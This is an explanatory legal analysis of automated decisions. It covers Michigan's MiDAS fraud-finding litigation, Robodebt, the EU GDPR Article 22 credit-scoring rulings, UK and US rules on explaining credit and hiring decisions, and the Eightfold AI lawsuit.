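The software logged each stage of a case and marked the stages it completed by itself with the word "batch." In the file of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, an employee had opened the investigations. The software then moved them from pending to closed within seconds, in steps marked "batch," at times between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A witness for the agency still testified that a human examiner had made the decisions. Employees did decide some cases, but they had to apply the same logic trees, which treated a claimant's failure to respond as fraud.

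### The state's own review

The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed cases from the previous two years. It re-examined 62,784 cases in which the accused person had not appealed, according to the state's account of the completed review (Michigan Public, 2017). *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from the business association SBAM, gives the reversal rate for cases that went to staff.

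| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Staff, after the computer flagged the case | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The 93% error rate given in many accounts comes from an earlier, narrower review, which covered only automated findings, according to the Associated Press (2017). The 85% figure comes from a review of nearly twice as many cases. Reviewers asked separately whether the agency had overpaid someone and whether that person had tried to commit fraud, so a claimant whose fraud finding was reversed may still have been overpaid.

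The lower reversal rate for staff may mean that people caught some of the computer's mistakes, or that the agency sent them stronger cases, since it didn't assign files at random. The staff rate of 44% is still very high. In an interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency traced 72% of the reversals in staff-handled cases to averaged quarterly wages. In those cases, staff had accepted a weekly income, calculated earlier in the process, that nobody had earned or reported.

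### Bauserman and the state's liability

In December 2014, the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman. He protested through its website before the deadline, but the agency took his tax refund the following June anyway. In September 2015 it declared its finding void, and it later returned the money.

Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency in state court under the due process clause of Michigan's constitution, which requires fair procedures before the government takes someone's property. They first had to show that they had met a six-month deadline. The state Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the six months began when the agency took the property. If they had begun with the notice of 3 December 2014, the deadline would have passed two weeks before the agency took Bauserman's refund.

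In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can claim damages from the state for violating its constitution, unless the constitution assigns enforcement of the right to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied. The state could also be liable for what its employees did, whether or not they were following official policy, so the claimants did not have to identify one official who was personally at fault.

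The vote was 4–3, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). Justice David Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature can create a right to damages, and that the majority had taken over its role. But the legislature had not given claimants a remedy for this kind of injury, since the benefits law dealt with appeals over individual claims.

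The agency agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024. More than 3,000 people could share it, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers. That averages less than $6,700 each, before any legal costs. The agency says computer errors led to false accusations against about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to be heard. The agency had separately promised $20.8 million in refunds, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

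In the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), the unemployment agency's director, Julia Dale, said the lawsuit had shown the computer system's limitations. But the agency's project manager had testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees.

### Cahoo and the individual defendants

Cahoo and four others went to federal court in 2017 under Section 1983, a civil rights statute. It does not allow damages claims against a state, so they sued 19 agency employees and three contractors. The employees invoked qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right already clearly established in law.

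At first this defence failed. In the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, including that a fraud finding immediately ended a person's right to benefits. The officials argued that MiDAS had caused the harm. Judge Eric Clay replied that "MiDAS did not create itself" and that the officials enforced its findings. He also rejected their demand for an earlier case with nearly identical facts, because requiring one would let officials violate people's rights with impunity by using new technology.

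CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had advised the agency and managed the project. FAST Enterprises had built the software and the templates for its letters. These contractors had no qualified immunity. They argued that they had not caused the harm, because the agency set the policies and made the final decisions.

They first argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury "fairly traceable" to the defendant. Lawson rejected this argument in the 2020 ruling, noting that the test demands less than but-for causation. He found the question harder to decide for CSG. Advice alone might not have been enough, but CSG had also worked on site as project manager and monitored the system's performance.

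The judge applied the stricter tests of causation in the second ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (Eastern District of Michigan, 2021). He reasoned that the agency could not have developed MiDAS without CSG's research and management. CSG had recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied reliable figures. It had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. The agency's decision to follow that advice was foreseeable, so it didn't break the chain of causation.

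This reasoning supports foreseeability better than but-for causation, because the agency might have hired another consultant and built much the same system. CSG also recommended a clearer questionnaire and suggested that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, but the agency did neither. But CSG helped write the specification for MiDAS, which required software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention".

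Lawson found FAST's argument about proximate cause more compelling, because the company may have had little control over the policies it coded. Witnesses disagreed about whether its employees had helped write the questionnaire, so he left the question for a jury. FAST also said it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson answered that the good-faith defence protects people who rely on existing law, and that Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims.

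He dismissed three managers from the case who had handled debt collection and bankruptcy, because the evidence did not show that they had approved the policies or forms. One of them, Debra Singleton, ran a collections unit that had no say in whether a debt was valid. When callers wanted to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow staff to transfer calls.

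Two officials remained. Sharon Moffett-Massey had directed the agency from April 2014. Her name appeared on the forms under the words "authorized by", but she said she had not approved them. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy group, said he lacked the authority to change them. He had recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud, but nobody had followed his advice.

By the time their appeal reached the Sixth Circuit in 2023, the case was much smaller. Lawson had dismissed one of the five plaintiffs and refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, partly because each claimant's case depended on whether that person had received notice. The evidence showed that the other four had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them, and that it took their money months or years after the accusations. Before taking the money, the agency had issued notices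 and offered an appeal.

Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton, writing for a 2–1 majority, granted both officials immunity because he found no earlier case that clearly prohibited this procedure. He did not decide whether the questionnaire was constitutional. He agreed that MiDAS was hard to defend as policy and that it made no sense to let a computer judge a person's intent. But Section 1983 does not make supervisors liable for what their subordinates do, and nobody had presented evidence linking the two officials to the undelivered letters, so they could be held liable only for their own part in the forms.

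Batchelder would have sent the case to a jury. In her view, the injury occurred when the agency issued the fraud finding, so the only protection beforehand was a questionnaire that did not mention fraud, and an appeal that people didn't know about came too late. The majority answered that the finding became final only after 30 days. Batchelder's account fits better with how the system worked, since the finding created the debt and most people would have had no reason to look for it.

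Dating the harm to the moment when the agency took the money therefore had opposite effects in the two lawsuits. It allowed the claim in *Bauserman* to proceed, but in *Cahoo* it made the notices count as advance warning, and the officials avoided liability.

The immunity ruling did not cover the contractors, who settled in January 2024, as Muyskens (2024) reported in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*. No jury decided how much of the harm CSG or FAST had caused. The firms had faced a possible trial for longer than the officials who directed their work. The agency had moved Moffett-Massey to other duties in January 2017.

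### A reviewer without reasons, and hardly any reviewer

The Dutch official was an unusual kind of nominal reviewer, with authority to demand documents and act on them but no way to test the suspicion that had prompted the review. In Michigan, the software often made the fraud finding overnight, without anyone reading the file. European data protection law limits decisions based solely on automated processing. Such a rule would address Michigan's problem more directly than the Dutch one.

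Michigan has since passed a law that requires human verification of fraud findings, according to the Associated Press (2017). The high reversal rate for staff findings suggests that human verification may not be enough by itself. An examiner who accepts the averaged wages and must treat silence as guilt will usually reach the same answer as the computer. Even under CSG's proposal, an examiner would have had to take the extra step of referring a case to a manager only if she disagreed with the software.

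In both systems, the person best placed to catch an error was the one accused. Dutch parents knew what they had paid for childcare, and Michigan workers knew which weeks they had been out of work. The agencies put the burden of proof on them and withheld the information they needed to meet it. Michigan could have exposed many of its errors with little effort by telling claimants which weeks and wages were in dispute, and by requiring evidence from employers before treating a claimant's failure to respond as fraud. The Dutch families also needed a different repayment rule, because some of them had made small mistakes.

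Australia went further than either government in identifying individuals. Its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used much the same false arithmetic as MiDAS. It spread people's annual income evenly across fortnights and demanded that hundreds of thousands of them repay welfare benefits. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It named ministers and senior officials and set out what each had known. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denied. In a sealed chapter, she referred some people for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times in total, but the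 government could no longer demote or dismiss the several who had already left.

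## The SCHUFA credit score in European law

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions like Michigan's fraud findings. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result.

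Credit scoring seemed to fall outside Article 22. On that view, the rule would apply to neither the vendor in the loan example, which did not make the decision, nor the lender, whose decision was not solely automated because an underwriter approved it.

### Why the court treated a score as a decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

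The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020. She challenged that decision before the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected SCHUFA's reading of Article 22, which applies only when there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it significantly affects the person. The court read "decision" broadly to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Calculating a score is therefore an automated decision in itself when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with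 someone.

On this reasoning, having a bank employee nominally review and sign the refusal doesn't protect the agency, because the judges looked for human involvement in calculating the score and found none. If the employee almost always follows the score, her record is evidence that the bank draws strongly on it.

The judges worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain how it had calculated the score. The bank could not explain it either, because banks generally don't have that information. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The ruling places the duty to explain on the agency, which knows how the score was calculated.

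The ruling also threatens the agency's business. The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains, so SCHUFA needs one of the article's exceptions for every score it covers. The Wiesbaden court thought that only paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act could authorise the scoring, and seriously doubted even that, because the provision regulates how companies use scores rather than how agencies produce them. The CJEU left this question to the Wiesbaden judges, but warned that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would automatically be in breach.

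### What "draws strongly" leaves open

Whether SCHUFA has made a decision now depends on how its customers use the score. The same score can be an automated decision at one bank and background information at another.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how German banks behave. It did not investigate this itself. Another national court that hears different evidence could find that a lender does not draw strongly on the score. The CJEU also described the score as playing a "determining role", but it set no percentage and did not list the evidence a court should consider. It is also unclear whether a court should look at lenders in general, one bank's usual practice or the refusal of one applicant.

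### What the agency must explain

A second case, from Vienna, concerned how much an agency has to tell people. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), there were clear signs that the profile behind the refusal had shown the opposite.

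An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The city of Vienna was supposed to enforce the decision but declined, saying the agency had done its duty, although the agency had given CK no further information. CK went to court again. A court-appointed expert said CK should receive the data used, the formula, and her value for each factor. So that CK could check these, the expert also wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

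The CJEU answered that a person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, since most people could not follow them. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. The agency also had to explain the difference between the score it sent CK and the profile it had actually used.

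Suppose an agency tells an applicant that her score would have been 40 points higher without an unpaid bill from 2023. If she did pay that bill, she knows what to dispute. She still does not know whether 40 more points would have got her the loan, because the lender chooses the cut-off. Under the GDPR, the lender owes her a similar explanation only if its decision was also solely automated. She may therefore get an explanation of the score but not of the lender's decision, which is a simple version of the problem that Hopkins, Cen and colleagues studied mathematically.

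The ruling also makes it harder for agencies to withhold an explanation by citing trade secrecy. An agency that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The judges rejected that approach because EU law requires the authority or court to weigh the interests in each case.

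This is a reasonable compromise, but the applicant may have to trust an official's reading of documents that she can't inspect. It can also be slow. CK's dispute was over €10 a month, and the CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had first agreed with CK.

### How SCHUFA, regulators and lawmakers responded

SCHUFA responded to the 2023 ruling by saying that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. This was also its best legal defence, since the ruling covers only scores on which a third party draws strongly. The claim is hard to reconcile with a single court's finding that banks refuse almost everyone whose score is too low, though that finding was not based on a survey of lenders.

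In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score that runs from 100 to 999 points and uses 12 published criteria. People can look up how many points they get for each one. That is much more than OQ was told, and close to the kind of explanation the CJEU described in CK's case.

German courts have reached different results. In March 2025, the regional court in Bamberg awarded a claimant €1,000 for a breach of Article 22. In November 2025, the Wiesbaden court decided in OQ's case that SCHUFA had to explain her score in more detail. Other courts have dismissed claims from people who could not show that a lender had based a decision on their score.

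Regulators can also act against the company that makes the final decision. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because its software rejected credit card applications from people with good credit and the company did not properly explain the rejections when the applicants asked. Responsibility was easier to establish in this case because the same company automated the decisions and dealt with the applicants.

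The German government tried to give scoring a firmer legal basis in a 2024 bill, which would also have banned the use of some data, such as home addresses. The bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved before the early election of February 2025.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new wording would set out when organisations *may* automate significant decisions. It would also let them rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. At present, a lender that claims automation is "necessary" for a contract has to explain why its staff couldn't make the decision. The proposal would make automated decisions easier to justify, though a score could still count as a decision.

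EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seemed to share some of these doubts. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early Council text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then reach a deal with the Council, so the existing Article 22 still applies. The Council also wants to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for access to data, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). That could matter to people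 like CK, whose case depended on the right of access.

### The British test of human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. The new rules, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect in February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes credit scoring. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

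In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities also said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The British Act makes a similar requirement law.

The underwriter in the loan example would probably fail this test, mainly because she has only a few minutes per file and can't see how the vendor produced the score. She also overturns only 4% of refusals, but that proves little on its own, since a careful reviewer would overturn few refusals if nearly all of them were sound. If the underwriter's involvement is not meaningful, the lender has made a solely automated decision and must tell the applicant about it, let her respond and contest it, and provide a human to intervene if she asks.

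In other respects the Act is more permissive than the EU's rule. Companies can automate most significant decisions without one of the three exceptions, as long as they provide these safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity.

The British test therefore deals directly with reviewers who review in name only, but it applies to the lender. A British credit agency could still argue that it makes no decision about anyone. The CJEU decided *SCHUFA* after Brexit, so British courts may consider the ruling but do not have to follow it. An applicant could have a right to a proper review by the lender, but the lender's staff still would not know how the agency had calculated her score.

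### Proving how much a bank relies on a score

The EU's approach applies to the agency only if the bank draws strongly on the score. Both companies therefore have a reason to say the bank gives it little weight. A court could check this claim against the bank's records.

Refusal rates can mislead. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications from people with poor scores, and each refuses 950. An expert then reruns the refused applications through each bank's system, changing only the score from poor to good.

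| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 950 | 950 |
| Approved when only the score changes | 900 | 95 |
| Share of refusals that depended on the score | 95% | 10% |

Both banks refuse 95% of people with poor scores, but only Bank A does so mainly because of the score. Bank B may refuse most of them because they also have low incomes.

The expert would need to check what other data Bank B uses. If the agency also supplies a list of missed payments, and the bank's model penalises those separately, correcting the score alone will not change the refusal. This is the overdetermination from the loan example. The agency's influence would be greater than 10%, even though the score itself made little difference.

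To test a human reviewer, who can't be rerun in the same way, an expert can compare applicants whose scores fall just above and just below a cut-off. If the two groups are otherwise much alike but staff approve 85% of the first and 15% of the second, the score is almost certainly the reason. Records of how often staff approve someone with a poor score, how long they take and what reasons they write down would also help. Without such records, a bank's statement that it "considers the whole application" is weak evidence.

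Even a score that carries little weight can determine the outcome of an individual case. A bank might award up to 1,000 points, of which at most 100 come from the agency's score, and require 600 for a loan. An applicant earns 570 points from everything else. The agency wrongly gives her a poor score worth 20 points, and the bank refuses her with 590. A correct score would have been worth 80 points, and she would have passed with 650. The bank can truthfully say that the score makes up a tenth of its assessment, even though she would have received the loan without the agency's mistake.

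The *SCHUFA* ruling can be read in two ways in her case. The phrase "in almost all cases" suggests that a court should look at the bank's general practice, and on that reading she would probably lose. But the ruling also refers to a third party drawing strongly on the value calculated for a particular person, which suggests that a court should look at her own application, where the value was decisive. The second reading protects applicants better, but an agency could not know in advance which of its scores would count as decisions.

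The burden of proof may matter more than the choice of test, because the applicant has none of these records. The GDPR requires whoever controls the processing of personal data to be able to demonstrate compliance with the law's basic principles. An agency that says its customers give its scores little weight should therefore have to support that claim, for example by requiring banks to report their refusal rates and override records. The ruling is much less useful to the applicant if courts expect her to prove how a bank uses the score.

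For loans, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, avoids some of this dispute. It lets borrowers ask the lender for an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, regardless of how much weight the score had. The lender can explain its own cut-off and reconsider the application, but a borrower who wants to know why the score was low must still ask the agency.

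## Adverse-action notices in American credit and hiring

Since the 1970s, American law has also split the explanation between the lender and the agency. An *adverse action* is a decision to deny someone credit, employment, insurance or a similar benefit, or to worsen its terms. When a lender takes one, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires it to give its reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires any company that based an adverse action on an outside report to say who supplied the report. Both laws apply to the lender in the loan example, whether or not an underwriter looked at the file. Of these two laws, only the FCRA applies to employers, so a rejected job applicant has no general federal right to reasons.

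### The lender's reasons

Congress amended the ECOA in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, partly to make discrimination harder to hide. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now maintains, sets out the details. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them.

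The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is not enough for a lender to say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not reach the passing score on its scoring system. According to the regulation's official commentary, the lender must name the factors it actually used, even if the applicant will not see how they relate to repaying a loan. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. It also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

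Lenders usually draw on a list of *reason codes*, short statements of the factors that lowered a person's score. A code as terse as "length of residence" is acceptable, and the lender doesn't have to add that the applicant moved in too recently.

### The supplier's name

The FCRA regulates consumer reporting agencies, such as Equifax and TransUnion, which gather information about people and sell reports on them. When a lender refuses someone wholly or partly because of such a report, it must:

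1. tell her about the refusal;
2. disclose any credit score it used, with the main factors that lowered the score;
3. give the agency's name, address and telephone number;
4. state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it;
5. tell her that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute any errors with the agency.

The fourth step separates the scorer from the decider by requiring the lender to state in its letter that the agency did not make the decision. This is usually fair, because the agency does not know where the lender set its cut-off. But the lender must include the statement however much the report influenced the decision. An American lender that refused almost everyone with a poor score would still have to tell each of them that the agency did not make the decision, whereas the European court in *SCHUFA* treated such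 a score as a decision in itself.

The agency does have to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and to investigate disputes. These duties work well for errors like a wrong address or somebody else's unpaid bill. They help much less with a score, because the FCRA lets agencies leave risk scores out of the file they show people. A separate provision gives people access to credit scores, but it covers only scores that predict whether someone will repay. A fraud score, which estimates whether an application is genuine, probably falls outside it.

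If the vendor is not a consumer reporting agency, the lender doesn't have to name it. The lender only has to tell the applicant that she can ask in writing, within 60 days, what kind of information it used. Applicants can sue lenders under the ECOA, but most federal courts have held that only government agencies can enforce the FCRA's rule on adverse-action notices.

### A refusal worked out in points

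Suppose a lender scores each application on five factors and approves anyone with at least 600 points. If an applicant gets 520, the lender can find the principal reasons for denying her by comparing her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. The commentary to Regulation B accepts this method.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
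|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fraud score | 45 | 100 | −55 |
| Card use (share of her credit limits in use) | 60 | 95 | −35 |
| Recent inquiries (lenders checking her credit) | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Length of credit history | 180 | 170 | +10 |
| Income | 195 | 180 | +15 |
| Total | 520 | 605 | −85 |

The reason codes, in order, are the fraud score, card use and recent inquiries. Her income and credit history are not reasons, since she did better on both than the people who passed. The order depends partly on the method, because the commentary also lets lenders compare her with all applicants. If all applicants averaged 75 points for the fraud score and 100 for card use, her shortfalls would be 30 and 40, and card use would come first.

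A rejected applicant who receives reason codes for card use and inquiries can work out that she should pay down her balances and stop applying for credit for a while. She can't act on "low vendor fraud score" because she doesn't know what caused it, which could be a new phone number, a recent move or a mistyped ZIP code. Regulation B forbids a very similar explanation, that the applicant failed to reach a passing score on the lender's own scoring system. Although that rule doesn't mention scores from other companies, the lender must still give a specific reason.

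Now suppose that the vendor tells the lender what lay behind the score. A newly registered phone number accounts for 30 of the 55 lost points, an address that doesn't match the phone records for 20, and an unfamiliar device for 5. The lender's list becomes:

- card use, 35 points;
- newly registered phone number, 30 points;
- address mismatch, 20 points;
- recent inquiries, 20 points.

The fraud score is no longer the biggest reason, because it ranked first only by combining several smaller factors. If the address is wrong, the applicant can now also see that and dispute it.

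To produce this list, the vendor has to explain its score and the lender has to convert the explanation into points. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues found that errors compound during this conversion. Vendors also have a legitimate reason to resist giving detailed codes, which could teach criminals which signals to fake. But a statement that the lender could not match an address to a phone number reveals little, and Regulation B's sample form already includes "unable to verify residence" as a reason.

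Even good reason codes don't show the applicant what would have changed the decision. She scored 520, 80 points below the cut-off, having lost 55 points for the fraud score, 35 for card use and 20 for recent inquiries. Recovering the points for both the fraud score and card use would have taken her to 610, enough to pass. If she had recovered only one of those, adding back the inquiry points would have brought her to 595 at most, so inquiries make no difference in any combination. The lender can still truthfully list them as a reason, and she could spend six months avoiding new applications without changing the result.

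Applied to the same numbers, the FCRA can give an odd result. In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), a case about insurance premiums, the US Supreme Court held that an adverse action is "based in whole or in part on" a report only if the report was a but-for cause of it. Suppose the vendor is a consumer reporting agency, and the data on card use and inquiries came from a credit bureau. Each company's report lowered the applicant's score by 55 points. If only one of those losses were removed, she would have had 575 points and the lender would still have refused her. Read literally, the test would not require the lender to name either supplier, although the two reports together caused the refusal, which is another case of overdetermination. A court might well consider the reports together, and a careful lender would send the notice anyway, since it costs almost nothing.

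### The Bureau's withdrawn guidance

Regulation B was written with simple scorecards in mind, and lenders have since moved to models that are much harder to interpret. In May 2022, the CFPB said in Circular 2022-03 that a lender using a complex algorithm must still give specific reasons, and that not understanding its own technology is no excuse. On that view, the lender in the example has to get the factors behind the fraud score or stop using the score.

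Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, addressed lenders' tendency to treat the sample form as a complete list of reasons and tick the closest one. The Bureau said lenders had to write their own reason if none of the printed ones was accurate. It also wanted more detail about unusual data. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of how she spent her money would probably have to describe the spending that counted against her, since "purchasing history" was too vague.

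On 12 May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* adds that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

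Withdrawing the circulars did not change lenders' duties, because the circulars only interpreted them. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the withdrawal notice did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents. Some of the 2023 circular also survives in Regulation B, whose appendix states that ticking the closest box is not enough if it isn't the factor the lender used. Applicants have lost the plain statement that opacity does not excuse a lender from these duties, and the sign that the Bureau meant to enforce it.

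The Bureau has also changed other parts of Regulation B, with a proposal in November 2025 and a final rule in 2026. In the proposal, it rejected claims of *disparate impact*, meaning discrimination shown by unequal effects on a protected group without proof of intent, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It did not change the duty to give specific reasons. That duty may now matter more, since someone who has to show that a lender meant to discriminate will want to know the lender's stated reasons.

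### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

The FCRA's hiring requirements apply only if an employer uses a consumer report. The employer must tell the applicant beforehand in a separate document and get her permission. Before rejecting her, it must send her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. After a reasonable wait, it can make the rejection final and send a second notice (Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, 2026). Unlike a borrower, the applicant therefore gets a chance to correct a mistake while the job is still open.

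Eightfold AI is a California company whose software ranks job applicants for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. On 20 January 2026 two applicants, Kistler and Bhaumik, sued it on behalf of everyone its software had evaluated. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold's "Match Score" is a consumer report and that Eightfold sold it without following the Act's rules.

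Erin Kistler has worked in product management for about 19 years and applied for several jobs at PayPal in December 2025. Sruti Bhaumik applied to Microsoft for a programme manager job in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither got an interview. The complaint does not give either applicant's score or identify a specific error, which is to be expected if they have never seen their reports.

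The Match Score runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The complaint, citing a post by an Eightfold engineer, describes three stages in calculating it. First, a language model compares the text of the application with the job description. The software then calculates more specific features, such as how far the applicant's skills overlap with the job's, which job titles she is likely to hold in future, and how closely she resembles people who have done the job well. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs combines these features into a prediction. According to the complaint, employers typically look only at the highest-ranked candidates.

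The FCRA defines a consumer report as a communication of information by a consumer reporting agency that

- bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living, and
- is used, expected to be used or collected, at least in part, as a factor in deciding whether she is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or certain other purposes.

A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". The definitions of "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" refer to each other, so a court has to decide more or less together whether the score is a consumer report and whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency.

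The score seems to meet the first definition easily. A prediction of how well a candidate will do at a job bears on her personal characteristics, and employers buy it to help choose whom to hire. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) notes that the FCRA has long covered opinions and evaluations as well as facts, and that using an algorithm to produce one doesn't by itself exempt it. Eightfold's documents say the Match Score measures a candidate's fit with one position and is not a stand-alone score for her. This distinction is weak, because a background check for a driving job also concerns a candidate's fitness for that job.

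It is harder to determine who does the assembling and evaluating. Eightfold said in its motion to dismiss that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). If an employer ranked its applicants in a spreadsheet, nobody would call the spreadsheet's maker a credit bureau. In its July reply, the company denied compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports, and called the FCRA a lasting solution "just to a different problem", according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

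The applicants, by contrast, say Eightfold adds information from public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, draws inferences about people's attitudes and intelligence, and keeps what it learns from one employer's applicants for use with another's. They rely partly on Eightfold's privacy policy and on advertisements in which it claims to have profiles of more than a billion people. As in *Cahoo*, the judge has to take plausible claims like these as true at this stage.

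Whether the act covers Eightfold may depend largely on what information its software uses to score an applicant. If the software reads only the CV she sent to PayPal and PayPal's job description, Eightfold looks like the maker of a tool, even if it trained the model on other people's careers. If the software also adds information about her from elsewhere, Eightfold is doing what a background-check firm does. The applicants' argument about training data is weaker than their argument about outside profiles, because the training data is mostly about other people. The CFPB took a broader view in a 2024 circular on hiring scores, which the complaint quotes. It said a company could be "assembling" information if it collected data about consumers to train an algorithm that scores workers. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Warns of FCRA Implications Associated with the Use of Workplace Tracking* (2024) advised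 developers who license software to employers to check whether the act covered them. The CFPB withdrew that circular in 2025 too.

An earlier case may help Eightfold. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, offered them a program called Desktop Underwriter that wrongly reported a past foreclosure for one couple. The Ninth Circuit held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency because, even if it assembled or evaluated information through the program, it did not do so to supply consumer reports to third parties (Justia, *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, 2019). One judge dissented. Ninth Circuit precedents bind the federal court in California that is hearing the Eightfold case.

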